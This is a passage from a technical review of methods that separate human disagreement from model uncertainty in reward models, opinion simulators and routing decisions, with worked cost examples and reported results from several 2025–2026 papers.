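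The real datasets had no such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other models. They used either an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models that rated each answer on six qualities. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores. Then they trained small reward models on four datasets and tested how often each gave the better of two answers a higher score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table shows the results for a 1-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the range over the three sources of labels.

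| Training data | Bradley–Terry on vote shares | Mean and variance | Mean and variance, with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

Predicting a variance without the labels did not help, and on three of the four datasets it did slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the labels improved the results on all four datasets, except when one of the label sources was used on PersonalLLM, a dataset whose "annotators" are ten reward models. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with Skywork labels beat the Bradley–Terry model by only 0.1 to 1.3 points.

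It is unclear how much of the gain comes from fixing the scale. Skywork scores 93% on RewardBench, far above any of these small models, so its labels also train them on a better model's ratings of each answer. The comparison methods did not use these labels, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on them would have been a fairer comparison.

### The variance is not a measure of ignorance

In this model the variance represents disagreement among people, and no output represents the model's uncertainty about the mean or the variance. Suppose the model has learned nothing about a local custom, and either everyone would rate an answer near 8 or everyone would rate it near 2. A second-order prediction would represent these possibilities as two narrow distributions. A single normal distribution has to merge them into a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, as if people's ratings varied that much.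 Nothing in the training makes the variance grow on an unfamiliar prompt, either.

The variance probably still includes some model uncertainty. The DeepSeek judges rated each answer once, at a setting that minimizes randomness, so their labels contain no human disagreement. If the reward model can't distinguish two answers that got different labels, it can only fit both by predicting a wider spread. The variance then partly measures how hard the judge is to predict.

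The selection experiments are consistent with this. Fang and colleagues had a chatbot write up to 64 answers to each prompt, picked one with the reward model, and graded the choice with a larger reward model. Picking by a low percentile of the predicted distribution gave better results than picking by a higher one. Subtracting half a standard deviation, as in the earlier example, means using the 31st percentile. This penalty would have no obvious benefit if the variance reflected only disagreement. Either the variance tracks the reward model's errors to some extent, or the larger model gives uncontroversial answers higher grades.

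Fang and colleagues also report that the labels weakened the correlation between the predicted means and spreads. A weaker correlation doesn't show that the spreads match how much people disagree.

### Learning the average and the spread separately

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (ICML 2026) describes a network designed to separate human disagreement from model uncertainty. One part learns the population's average preference, and another learns a proxy for how widely preferences vary. The two parts are trained on separate gradient paths, so an error in one estimate changes only the part that produced it. If they shared layers, as is usual, an error in either estimate would adjust the same weights and make the estimates depend on each other.

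On synthetic data with known answers, the model ranked items by model uncertainty much better than a standard ensemble did, and by disagreement about as well. On the HelpSteer3 comparisons where annotators disagreed, its two estimates were much less correlated than the ensemble's. The synthetic test is the stronger evidence because, as with the image classifiers discussed earlier, a low correlation doesn't prove that each estimate measures the right thing.

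The paper proposes collecting more annotations for an item if model uncertainty is high, or preserving the disagreement in its training label if the dispersion is high. This rule would send case B to more annotators and keep case A as an even split. In a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, the results were in the predicted direction.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for classifying text. Five small predictors on top of a fixed language model estimate the probability that, for example, a restaurant review praises the service. The variance across their estimates represents model uncertainty. A separate output is trained directly on how much the annotators disagreed. The system handles cases automatically when both numbers are low and abstains when both are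 high. If only model uncertainty is high, it requests more data, and if only disagreement is high, it sends the case to a person.

The output trained on disagreement worked fairly well. On restaurant reviews, in the version built on the small language model DistilBERT, its correlation with how often annotators answered "unknown" was 0.74, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The variance across the five predictors was much less informative, with a correlation with mistakes of only 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two numbers must remain distinct because they come from different parameters, but that does not make either number accurate. Five predictors that share a language model can also share its mistakes.

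*AERO* (2026) uses an ensemble to choose which comparisons to label during RLHF. It treats a comparison as ambiguous if the individual predictors each give a probability close to 50%, and it filters these out so that the labels go to comparisons on which confident predictors disagree. This is the entropy split again, with each predictor's output as one possible opinion distribution.

### An ensemble that stands for people

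An ensemble of reward models can also represent disagreement in the population instead of the developer's uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, the reward models that score it higher should have 60% of the weight.

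The measure of error is

average of (share of the ensemble − share of the people)²

over all pairs. Despite the name, this is a per-question test like the one described earlier, which is stricter than ordinary calibration.

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to identify groups of like-minded annotators and train a reward model for each. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second population, all six orders are equally common. Every pair of answers splits 50–50 in both populations, so the comparisons look identical. Yet a third of the second population thinks Y is best, and nobody in the first does. Halpern and colleagues therefore accept any ensemble that matches these pairwise shares, rather than trying to recover the true groups. Such an ensemble can still be wrong about which of three answers people like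 best.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable (unless P = NP), even with a single prompt and known vote shares, but a small ensemble can be approximately calibrated. If we drew 25 people at random and used one reward model for each, the ensemble's only error would be the sampling error of a 25-person panel, which is typically at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can also leave out reward models with extreme preferences without losing much accuracy.

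The method trains the reward models one at a time. Each new model learns to predict the gap between the vote shares and the current ensemble's predictions, and then all the weights are adjusted. On MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, ensembles of two to four reward models already had a lower error than any single reward model that always favors one answer. The gains leveled off at around six models.

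That benchmark is fairly easy to beat on divided questions. A single reward model that always picks the majority answer has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60–40 split. A Bradley–Terry model can instead output a probability of 60%, which would have no error. The ensemble's advantage is that each reward model can train its own chatbot, and several chatbots can preserve the split. A chatbot trained on a single score tends to give the majority's answer every time.

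The method has no separate way to represent ignorance. In case B, the ensemble can at best split evenly, which makes its members look like two camps of people. One therefore can't treat disagreement within such an ensemble as a sign that the reward model needs more data, though one might with an ordinary ensemble. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could pick one of the chatbots at random for each request, in proportion to its weight. This reflects the public accurately in case A, but in case B it gives half of the users an answer that 90% of people consider worse.

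### One spread for two purposes

A normal distribution describes a polarized panel poorly. If half of the raters give an answer 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, the average is 2, which nobody chose. Wang, He and colleagues report this kind of split in HelpSteer2, where 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

Their diffusion reward model can represent such cases because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution of rewards. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt and the answer, until a reward is left. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may form several clusters. The main version was trained on 569,000 examples rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence.

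Wang, He and colleagues first tested whether the spread describes human disagreement. For helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ratings than a baseline that always predicts the overall distribution of ratings (a distance of 0.80 against 1.03). For correctness, the model beat the baseline on this measure but was slightly worse on two others. The model's output had separate clusters for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of answers with both low and high ratings. So the spread contains information about disagreement. But the clusters for answers on which raters nearly agreed suggest that it also contains something else, which could be the model's own uncertainty or random variation in the 32 samples.

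They then used the spread as a measure of reliability. When the reward model compares two answers, it counts how often a reward drawn for one exceeds a reward drawn for the other. A result near 50% marks the decision as uncertain. Refusing the most uncertain 30% of decisions made the rest more accurate:

| Test | All decisions | After refusing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best answer, MATH | 50.8% | 57.0% |
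| Choosing the best answer, GPQA (science) | 44.7% | 48.3% |
| Comparing two answers, helpfulness | 80.8% | 88.1% |
| Comparing two answers, harmlessness | 74.0% | 78.5% |

Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is reasonable for deciding when to refuse, because refusing avoids a mismatch between the predicted preference and the label whether the model knows too little or the raters were divided. The improvement on the mathematics problems can't come from detecting differences in values, because those problems have an answer key. It shows that the spread also tracks the model's errors.

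A developer deciding what to do with the refused decisions still has to tell human disagreement from model uncertainty. More labels would help where the model has too little data, but would mostly confirm an even split where people disagree. The 32 rewards can't separate the two cases because they are all drawn from one predicted distribution, like repeated runs of a language model.

Wang, He and colleagues also used the spread to choose among answers when refusing was not allowed. They subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score, which penalizes contested answers along with uncertain predictions, as in the example at the start of this section. This improved accuracy in every setting they report, by at most 0.4 percentage points. With 32 candidates, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 57.8%.

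HelpSteer2's repeated ratings could help separate human disagreement from the model's own uncertainty. A developer could train the diffusion model to predict one rater's score from the prompt, the answer and another rater's score, as Johnson and colleagues did with pairs of labels. That would show how much of the spread came from the model's uncertainty, and a penalty could use that part alone.

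## Choosing between predicting, asking the panel and abstaining

Someone who gets a forecast of 50% from a simulator can use it, ask real people, or give no answer. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that assigns a penalty to each option and picks the one with the lowest. For each question, the router decides whether to accept a cheap model's prediction or consult an "oracle", such as a large model or a human expert. For an opinion panel, the cheap model is the simulator and the oracle is the panel.

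### Three prices

The price of a prediction depends on how one penalizes errors. Suppose the penalty, or loss, is the squared error on the next panelist's verdict, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If a share s of the population says yes and the simulator predicts p, the average loss is

s(1 − s) + (s − p)².

The first term is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a forecaster who knows s. The second is the reducible loss, which knowing s would remove. Peale and colleagues assume that asking reveals s, for a fee α, and that abstaining has a fixed cost β:

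- predicting costs the irreducible loss plus the reducible loss;
- asking costs the irreducible loss plus α;
- abstaining costs β.

If the reducible loss is greater than α, asking the panel is better than predicting, and it is also better than abstaining if the irreducible loss is less than β − α. If the reducible loss is less than α, predicting is better than asking, and it is also better than abstaining if the two losses add up to less than β.

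The simulator has no access to s, so it has to use the expected losses. For squared error, these are its disagreement and its model uncertainty, measured as variances. The table applies the rule with a penalty of 0.05 for asking and 0.20 for abstaining.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reducible loss | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cost of predicting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost of asking | 0.30 | 0.14 |
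| Cost of abstaining | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cheapest action | Abstain | Ask |

Total uncertainty is 0.25 in both columns, so a rule based on it has to treat the two cases alike. If they are equally common, its best option is to abstain on every question, which gives an average loss of 0.20. Abstaining in case A and asking the panel in case B reduces the average loss to 0.17.

Peale and colleagues' summary of their rule, to abstain when irreducible uncertainty is high, holds only if the penalty for abstaining is low enough. With a penalty of 0.30, predicting would be the best action in case A. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether the verdict is yes or no, so predicting is always better than abstaining when the penalty is above 0.25.

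### What is the prediction for?

The rule abstains in case A, even though the simulator has the exact split of public opinion, because the loss measures how well it guesses one person's verdict. Nobody can do that reliably in an evenly divided population. With these penalties, the rule does not predict whenever the "yes" share is known to be between 28% and 72%. That would exclude most of the controversial questions that people want opinion panels for.

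If the task is to report the opinion distribution, the loss is (s − p)², without the irreducible part. In case A, the loss is now 0 for predicting, 0.05 for asking and 0.20 for abstaining. In case B, the losses are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.20. The simulator should still ask in case B, but it should predict in case A, because a known even split is a correct answer.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) builds this idea into a system that can only predict or abstain. The system abstains if its expected regret exceeds a set threshold, where regret is its loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution. For squared error, expected regret is the model uncertainty, measured as a variance.

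In tests on simulated data from noisy curves, averaged over 3,000 trials, the rule had the lowest regret at every training set size. With little data, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the total was model uncertainty. With more data, most of the total was noise, and the total-uncertainty rule increasingly abstained where the data were noisy instead of where the model lacked knowledge. Because the tests scored regret, they favored the rule designed to minimize it. A user who needs to predict individual verdicts should still consider total uncertainty.

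A third target is the majority outcome. If the simulator knows that the population leans 60–40, its squared error on the next verdict is 0.24, high enough for it to abstain in the example above. Yet it can predict the majority of a 101-person panel with 98% confidence. In case A, either side is equally likely to win the majority, and the most useful output is probably that the vote is too close to call.

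### Sorting questions into bins

Peale and colleagues estimate the two losses with the grouping method of Ahdritz and colleagues, which sorts questions that each have several human answers into bins, usually by the simulator's prediction. For a new question, the router averages the two losses over the questions in its bin and takes the action with the lowest total loss, including any penalty for asking the panel or abstaining. The penalties and the loss function are used only in this last step, so a developer can change them without retraining anything.

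The router takes the same action on every question in a bin. Cases A and B both have a prediction of 50%, so sorting by prediction puts them in the same bin. If they are equally common, the bin's average irreducible loss is 0.17 and its average reducible loss is 0.08. Asking the panel then gives a total loss of 0.22, and the router abstains on every question in the bin, as the rule based on total uncertainty does. To send only case B to the panel, the router must also sort questions by another feature, such as whether they concern a local custom.

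One of the paper's synthetic examples has the same structure. In one region of the inputs, the true probability of "yes" is always 50%. In another, it swings between 25% and 75% too quickly for the network to fit, so the network predicts about 50% in both. Peale and colleagues compared the best routing decisions possible with two sets of bins, and ten bins based on the input did better than thirty based on the network's prediction.

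The paper's guarantee has the same limitation, since it compares the router with the best rule that sees only the simulator's prediction. If the loss never exceeds M and the opinion distributions predicted for each group of questions are within a distance ε of the true ones, the router's average loss is at most M × ε higher than that rule's. For squared error on a single verdict, M is 1, and an average error of one percentage point in the "yes" shares corresponds to an ε of 0.02. The router would therefore lose at most 0.02 more per question, on average, than the best such rule.

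The guarantee holds for any penalties on asking the panel or abstaining, and for any loss that is lowest on average when the forecast matches the true probabilities. But it doesn't ensure that the router will do nearly as well as one that knows the true opinion distribution for each question. In the mixed bin, the router can satisfy the guarantee perfectly and still have a loss of 0.20, when separating the cases would reduce it to 0.17.

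### Gains on synthetic data, little on real data

In the main synthetic experiment, the weak model learned from 10,000 examples with one label each. The router estimated its losses from another 5,000 inputs with 100 labels each, and the test used 500,000 more. The router could only predict or ask. With the same number of questions to the oracle, it reduced the loss much more than a router based on total uncertainty, which used many of its questions on ambiguous inputs where the oracle couldn't help.

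The real datasets included SNLI, which contains sentence pairs with five human labels each. The weak model was a version of the language model BERT with about 100 million parameters and an accuracy of 85%. Peale and colleagues used about 5,000 pairs to estimate the losses and tested on another 5,000. They sorted the pairs by predicted label and by ten levels of confidence, which gives 30 bins of roughly 170 pairs each.

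With a penalty of 0.05 for asking the panel and a penalty for abstaining that varied from 0.1 to 0.8, the router that could predict, ask or abstain had a lower overall penalty than versions that could only predict or ask, or only predict or abstain. This is a modest result, because an extra option can increase the penalty only if the router chooses it in the wrong cases.

The method gained little in the harder comparison, with total uncertainty. On SNLI, ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, most methods came close to the best result possible with the same bins once the weak model was calibrated. The router had a clear advantage before calibration, but Peale and colleagues attribute most of it to correcting the weak model's miscalibrated probabilities.

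The reason is that reducible and irreducible loss rose and fell together. If 30% of the total loss is reducible on every question, for example, ranking questions by total loss gives the same order as ranking them by reducible loss. Mucsányi and colleagues had found similar correlations among image classifiers. Peale and colleagues suspect that the correlation came from how the models were trained or from their own choice of bins, because the amount of human disagreement varied considerably within each dataset. They recommend checking whether separating the losses matters before building a router that relies on the separation.

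The correlation may also not hold on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a system that reads facial expressions. On ordinary photographs, how much annotators disagreed correlated with both the system's estimate of disagreement (0.66) and its estimate of model uncertainty (0.59), so the two estimates were hard to tell apart. Model uncertainty was high on inputs unlike the training data. A single threshold would have grouped these inputs with the ambiguous faces, but two thresholds could separate them.

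Even if both losses give the same ranking, a developer still has to choose a cutoff for asking the panel. The tests with two actions avoided this choice by comparing the methods at every possible cutoff, which Peale and colleagues acknowledge favors the simpler methods. With a total loss of 0.25 and a fee of 0.05, asking is worthwhile if 30% of the loss is reducible (0.075) but not if 10% is (0.025), and the developer can't tell which is the case from the total alone.

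The router's flexibility was a clearer advantage. Peale and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the reducible loss directly. For the loss it was trained on, this model did about as well as the router on SNLI and better on some other datasets. But its performance fell when they switched to different losses without retraining, while the router's did not.

The SNLI results are calculated as if the five annotators were the whole population, which exaggerates the value of asking. In an evenly split population, the average variance within a group of five answers is 0.20 instead of 0.25. The missing 0.05, which equals the fee for asking in the example, counts as reducible loss even in case A, where there is nothing left to learn. Peale and colleagues mention a correction for small numbers of labels but didn't use it in the experiments.

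Uncertainty estimates that work for abstaining may not work for other purposes. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested one set of estimates on emotion labels, both for rejecting predictions and for choosing which texts to label next. Choosing texts by mutual information failed badly, while choosing them by entropy or at random remained stable.

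### Ten people are not an oracle

The loss of 0.14 for asking in case B assumes that the panel reveals the true opinion distribution, but ten real panelists give only an estimate. If the user replaces the simulator's forecast with the panel's "yes" share, sampling error adds a variance of 0.09/10 = 0.009. The loss for asking is then 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.149, still below the 0.20 for abstaining. Asking remains the action with the lowest loss as long as the fee for all ten panelists is below about 0.10.

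Updating the simulator's beliefs with the answers works better. In case B, the answers only need to show which of the two populations is real. The table gives the total cost of asking in case B, with a fee of 0.05 however many people answer.

| People asked | Using their "yes" share alone | Updating the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.140 |
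| Everyone | 0.140 | 0.140 |

A single answer is slightly better than abstaining if the user updates the forecast with it, but a user who doesn't update needs two answers to do better than abstaining. In case A, replacing the forecast with the share among ten people raises the cost from 0.25 to 0.325, because the user pays the fee and adds sampling error to a forecast that was already right.

Real panels usually charge per person. If each answer costs 0.005, so that ten cost 0.05 as before, a user who relies on the "yes" share alone should ask four people, because a fifth answer would cost slightly more than it saves. With four answers, the total cost is about 0.13.

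In an appendix, Peale and colleagues treat asking one, three or ten experts as separate actions with separate fees, and prove a similar guarantee for this larger set of actions. The proof works because the expected error of a random group depends only on its size, the way its answers are combined and the true opinion distribution. The proof doesn't cover a panel that differs from the population. If the available panelists lean 10 points too far toward "yes", this bias adds 0.01 to the expected squared error however many of them answer.

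### Deferring to a stronger model

When no panel is available, a developer may send difficult questions to a stronger model instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, ICLR 2026) develops estimates for deciding when to do so. One of them estimates the grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same predicted probability have different true probabilities. For the earlier simulator, which was perfectly calibrated but 40 points off on every question, the grouping loss under squared error is 0.4², or 0.16.

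They also estimate the excess decision risk, which is the extra loss from acting on the predicted probability instead of the true one. This risk depends on the decision as well as on the model's uncertainty. Suppose a moderator removes a comment only if at least 95% of people would object to it. In case B the true share is either 90% or 10%, so the comment stays up either way and the excess risk is zero. If the moderator instead removes comments that more than half of people object to, the same uncertainty leads to the wrong decision half of the time.

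*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* split this excess risk into a part caused by miscalibration and a part caused by grouping loss. Recalibration can remove only the first part. Case B has no miscalibration, so the simulator needs more information or further training.

Melo and colleagues applied their estimates to language models answering questions with some inherent randomness. They found substantial grouping loss, though less in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions. They then built a cascade in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over when the prediction has a high excess decision risk. The cascade was more accurate and cost less than competing methods.

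On questions about values, the stronger model may make the same errors as the first, as the strongest models often did in the survey tests by Bang and colleagues. Before relying on a cascade, a developer would need to check that the second model's answers to the deferred questions are closer to human answers than the first model's.

### Acting on a divided panel

Sometimes the task is to act, and a well-informed simulator reports that the public is divided. Content moderation is a common example, because a platform has to leave a comment up or take it down. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, assigns a cost to each action. If a share s of people consider a comment toxic,

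- leaving it up costs s times the price of a harmful comment;
- removing it costs 1 − s times the price of wrongful removal;
- escalating it to a person costs a fixed amount.

If wrongly removing a comment is three times as bad as leaving a harmful one up, the platform should remove only comments that at least 75% of people consider toxic. Yadav points out that a 50% share represents a conflict of values, not a 50% chance that the action is objectively wrong, even though the calculation looks like an ordinary risk calculation. Escalation passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it, but there may be no correct answer for that person to find.

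Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments that people had rated. The closeness of its toxicity probability to 50% barely correlated with how divided the raters were (−0.04). The average entropy of its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, had a correlation of 0.60. But closeness to 50% was better for choosing which comments to escalate to reduce losses. This result doesn't separate disagreement from model uncertainty, because the loss from acting on an evenly divided comment is high even if the model predicts the split exactly. But it shows that a measure that helps find contested comments can be a poor guide to which comments are worth escalating.

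A chatbot has more options than a moderator. It could always give the majority's answer, or it could choose answers at random in proportion to their support. If 60% of users prefer one answer and the rest prefer another, the first policy suits 60% of users and the second suits 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). However, the second policy gives the minority its preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews evidence that current training pushes models toward majority or culturally dominant views, and lists alternatives that aim to preserve a range of views.

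The chatbot could also present several views, so that one moderate answer doesn't hide clusters of people with incompatible values, a problem described in *Justice After Identity* (2026). The same work also raises the question of whether a model should represent average opinion at all, rather than expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. These alternatives would require different panels or no panel.

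A model could also decline to answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares refusing all moral dilemmas, applying fixed rules consistently, and weighing the details of a situation as people do, but leaves the choice open. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also call it an open question whether a model should refuse, seek clarification or state its own position.

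Developers can use uncertainty estimates to learn that the public really is divided, but not to settle whether a simulator should predict, ask the panel or abstain. In the example, the simulator abstained in case A only because somebody had set the penalty for abstaining at 0.20. For a chatbot asked whether a parent may secretly read a fourteen-year-old's messages, the penalty has to reflect how bad it is to leave the parent without an answer, and two developers with identical forecasts could reasonably disagree about that.
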